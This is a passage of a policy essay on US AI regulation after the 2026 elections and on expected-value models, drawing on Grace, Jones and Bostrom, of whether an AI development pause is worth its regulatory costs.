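The new majority has not agreed on a plan. Incoming committee chairs have promised many investigations, including of how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has published proposals that include mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and a power to halt the release of models that pose catastrophic risks. The last proposal would write into law roughly the power that Commerce claimed in June.

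The House also has a bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. After an AI accident, the caucus plans to contact people in industry and the intelligence agencies, work out what went wrong and advise Congress. If it can do this quickly, Congress might be less likely to pass the angry, ill-informed law that Rob Wiblin expects after a severe incident.

States may act before Congress does. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Many of their candidates had promised to address data centres or digital surveillance. New state laws could follow California's model. They could instead differ so much that companies struggle to comply with them all, which would strengthen the industry's case for a federal law that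 overrides them.

### What 2027 could settle

The government's response to another model with alarming abilities would be the best evidence of how it regulates AI without a general pause. That regulation will look arbitrary if Commerce sends a second unexplained letter, especially if it again treats one company more harshly than its rivals. If the government instead uses the review under Executive Order 14409, publishes its reasons and treats similar models alike, its actions in June 2026 will look more like a clumsy first attempt.

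A new law would change the comparison more than either of these. If Congress passed a bill letting an agency block a dangerous model for a limited time, with written reasons and an appeal, and Trump signed it, opponents of a pause could say the country got a proper process without stopping development. If he vetoed the bill, or it fell short of 60 votes in the Senate, supporters of a pause would have a stronger argument that ordinary politics is too slow. That failure would not prove that a pause would help, though, because the same senators and president would have to approve one.

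The courts may never decide whether using a model from abroad counts as an export, because the government has lifted the controls and could argue that there is nothing left to decide. From January, developers' reports under New York's law, and the state's response when a company reports late, will show whether a modest disclosure law affects how companies behave.

Two federal interventions are too few to reveal a pattern, so someone should keep a public list of them. Each entry could record the reason officials gave, the time between the first warning and the order, how many days the model was unavailable, and how officials treated other models with similar test results. A few more entries would make it much easier to tell whether officials singled out Anthropic or were reacting to a new level of capability.

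## How much over-regulation would be worth accepting

Two people can expect a pause to lead to the same rules and still disagree about whether the pause is worth it. Katja Grace thinks the stakes of over-regulation are minuscule compared with those of under-regulation. She also doesn't worry much about badly designed rules, because she expects that they would usually slow AI development unintentionally.

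Her comparison is easy to accept if over-regulation only means delay, because a country can still build the technology five years late, but nobody can recover from extinction. Delay would also harm people, though, since about 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might save some of them and make others much richer. On LessWrong, wolajacy argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than running a moderate existential risk, because without it everyone alive today would die anyway. On that view, a lasting ban would be a catastrophe, and so would the permanent tyranny that Nora Belrose fears a worldwide pause could lead to.

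### A simple model

A pause is worth its regulatory cost if

*F* × *L* > (*D* × *c*) + (*B* × *K*) + (*T* × *M*)

where

- *F* is the fall in the chance of catastrophe, and *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens;
- *D* is the number of years of delay, and *c* is the cost of each year;
- *B* is the chance of a lasting ban, and *K* is its cost;
- *T* is the added chance of tyranny, and *M* is its cost.

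Over-strict rules count as delay. A two-year pause followed by rules that hold AI back by another three years is a delay of five.

Let 100 units be the loss if everyone alive died. Suppose three people agree that a pause would cause five years of delay, a 5 per cent chance of a lasting ban and an extra 0.5 per cent chance of tyranny, which they all consider 60 per cent as bad as extinction. They disagree only about AI:

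- The worried person thinks the pause would cut the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points. Each year of delay costs 0.1 units, as much as about 8 million deaths, and a lasting ban costs 20.
- The relaxed person accepts those costs but thinks the pause would cut the chance of catastrophe by only one point.
- The hopeful person agrees with the worried one about the danger but expects safe AI to end ageing and disease.

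The losses are much higher on the hopeful person's assumptions. If AI could prevent every death, a year's delay would lead to about 62 million preventable deaths, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. For the lasting ban, we can use the assumptions in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and could have about 1,400 with it. Compared with a future in which AI goes well, each person would lose 1,400 years to extinction and 1,360 to a ban, which is 97 per cent as much.

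| | Worried | Relaxed | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of catastrophe | 5% × 100 = 5 | 1% × 100 = 1 | 5% × 100 = 5 |
| Delay | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 |
| Lasting ban | 5% × 20 = 1 | 5% × 20 = 1 | 5% × 97 = 4.85 |
| Tyranny | 0.5% × 60 = 0.3 | 0.5% × 60 = 0.3 | 0.5% × 60 = 0.3 |
| Benefit minus costs | +3.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 |

Only the worried person should want this pause. The relaxed person opposes it because of the first row, but would support it if it cut the risk by more than 1.8 points. The hopeful person would need a cut of 8.9 points, mainly because of the possible ban.

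The worried person could accept a great deal of over-regulation, since the surplus of 3.2 units would offset another 32 years of delay. The added chance of tyranny would have to rise to almost 6 per cent, about twelve times the assumed figure, to change this person's mind.

The relaxed and hopeful people would both gain from the pause if the chance of a lasting ban fell from 5 per cent to just under 1 per cent. A credible end date could therefore persuade both to support it, even though they disagree about nearly everything else. But the gain would be small, and an end date might make the pause less effective because the pause could lapse before the rules were ready. If it became a fifth less effective, neither would have a reason to support it.

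### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones has studied a similar choice without the regulators. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, imagines that AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year that people use it. Society decides how long to use it before stopping for good, and keeps the wealth it has gained. If *T* is the number of years, *c* is how much each person consumes at the end and *u*(*c*) is how good life is at that level, society should choose *T* to maximise

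*e*^(−0.01*T*) × *u*(*c*)

In Jones's model, how long society should continue with AI depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. Society should continue while that ratio is below 10 and stop when it reaches 10. This threshold is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction. Jones starts the ratio at 6, and it rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and get less from each extra dollar.

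How long society should use AI depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value, and two assumptions common in economics give very different answers. With logarithmic utility, doubling someone's income adds the same amount to their welfare however rich they already are. Society should then use AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster (*u* contains −1/*c* instead of log *c*), society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and have run about a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

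If the second assumption is closer to the truth, Grace is right that lost income is a weak argument against strict rules. Lost lives are harder to dismiss. Bostrom's summary of the work on this question reports that people in Jones's model should tolerate much more existential risk if AI also reduces ordinary deaths. This is because they are then weighing lives against lives, and people don't tire of living longer as quickly as they tire of buying things.

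In a newer paper, which he lists in the slides for *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones asks how much people should spend on making AI safer. He draws a comparison with Covid, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output in response to a risk of death of roughly 0.3 per cent. The same reasoning can give a rough estimate of how much a pause would be worth. American agencies typically value preventing one death at $10 million or more, so cutting everyone's chance of dying by a tenth of a percentage point is worth about $10,000 a person. A pause that lowered American incomes by 2 per cent for five years would cost about the same. Most people who fear an AI catastrophe would expect a decent pause to cut the risk by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

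In Jones's 2024 model, waiting can't make AI safer. Tom Houlden added that possibility in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), an extension of the model for readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, and calculated the best length of pause under various assumptions. In August 2025, Houlden reported a coding error that had produced the best choice among similar options instead of the best one overall. With the error corrected, a pause was the best choice in some cases. Small changes like this can alter a formal result for or against a pause, so its sensitivity to them is worth checking before quoting it.

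### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom compares superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. He counts only people who are alive now. If launching superintelligence carries a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises their life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years is more than the 40 years they would otherwise have left, so any risk below about 97 per cent is acceptable by this measure. That limit depends largely on a cure for ageing. If AI added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

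These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, he usually finds that the best delay is zero or a few years. Waiting longer makes sense if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. It also makes more sense if people care less about the distant future, because centuries of extra life then count for less.

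The model probably overstates the harm of a short wait. Bostrom assumes everyone has the same chance of dying each year, so a remaining life expectancy of 40 years implies that 2.5 per cent of people die annually. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is equivalent to about 0.75 per cent a year, because most people alive today are far from old. If superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and researchers can reduce that risk by a tenth of its level each year, a year's wait raises the chance of a successful launch from 80 to 82 per cent. If 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, a person's chance of reaching a successful launch is still 80 per cent (0.82 × 0.975), so waiting achieves nothing. At the real death rate, that chance rises to 81.4 per cent, and waiting stays worthwhile for several years.

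In a more detailed version, researchers learn fastest once they have a superintelligent system to study but have not yet released it. Bostrom therefore often favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This resembles the surgical pause in the 2023 debate. The Sanders-Casar bill fits this approach poorly because it would stop companies well before that point.

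Bostrom also models a pause that depends on safety tests instead of having a fixed length. A system with a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe passes each test nine times in ten, and one with a 20 per cent chance passes eight times in ten, so the tests mostly identify very dangerous systems. Even these crude tests help, because people can launch early when the results are good and wait when they are bad. But Bostrom assumes a decision-maker who follows the evidence. An official who expects to be blamed for accidents but never for delays would be slow to act on good results, so a real pause would probably last longer than the best one in the model. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

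His calculations also suggest that if medicine cut age-related deaths by 90 per cent within five years without superintelligence, waiting 50 years would do about as much harm as waiting ten years at today's death rates. A pause that exempted specialised medical AI would therefore do less harm than one that covered it, provided such tools could produce new treatments without frontier models.

### Whether the rules work, and whether anyone can repeal them

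The first row of the table assumes that the rules reduce the risk. If Astral Codex Ten is right about regulators, even clumsy rules would make AI somewhat safer. That seems reasonable for a limit on training but doubtful for rules about the noise and water use of data centres, which could slow AI a little without making any particular system safer. If development moved abroad, as Anton Leicht predicts, the risk would rise, and the pause would not be worthwhile even if the regulation did little harm.

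The relevant fall is also only the part that a pause adds to what milder rules would achieve. If compulsory audits and security standards would achieve four of the worried person's five points by themselves, the pause would add only one, and its balance would be −0.8, the same as the relaxed person's. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes this seem plausible by arguing that supposedly new risks usually resemble old ones and that the remedies are less sweeping than people who predict catastrophe think. The essay also questions the assumptions and mathematics behind precise estimates of doom, which is a good reason not to treat *F* as a measurement. But someone who refuses to estimate *F* still has to decide whether to pause, and that decision will imply that *F* is above or below some number.

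The model also treats a ban as either lasting or absent, but real rules can last for any length of time. Suppose we replace the 5 per cent chance of a lasting ban with rules that, after the five years, stop all progress until legislators repeal them. If the chance of repeal is the same each year, the average wait is one divided by that chance, so a 10 per cent chance means ten years. The worried person could accept an average wait of 42 years, which requires a yearly chance of repeal of about 2.4 per cent. The hopeful person could accept 15 months, which requires about 80 per cent. American biologists got looser rules within a few years in the 1970s, while four states took between 26 and 43 years to relax their restrictions on nuclear plants. The worried person might accept waits like these, but even the biologists' wait would be far too long for the hopeful person.

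### Whose losses count

People who are old or ill have the most to lose from delay, and Bostrom concludes that they should prefer an earlier launch than young, healthy people. He concludes the same about people whose lives are going badly. Giving priority to the worst off would therefore shorten the pause. But the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

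The answer depends most on whether we count future generations. When Bostrom argued earlier for accepting a delay of millions of years, he counted everyone who might ever live, and he has not renounced that approach. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he explained that he had left that approach out to save space and that an overall judgment would have to consider more than the paper does.

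Suppose counting future people makes extinction a hundred times as bad. The hopeful person's benefit from a pause rises from 5 units to 500, while five years of delay does about as much harm as before. If a ban would last only a century or so, the harm from over-regulation is minuscule by comparison, as Grace claims. But a permanent ban or a permanent tyranny would also harm everyone born later. If both harms are also a hundred times as large, they total 515 units (485 from the ban and 30 from tyranny), and the pause is again not worth having.

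If we count future people, a delay of some years hardly matters, and the answer depends on how likely the delay is to be permanent. Grace can dismiss the harm of over-regulation because she also thinks people would eventually start building AI again. Someone who shared her concern for the future but thought the chance of a permanent ban was as high as the reduction in extinction risk would have no reason to agree with her.
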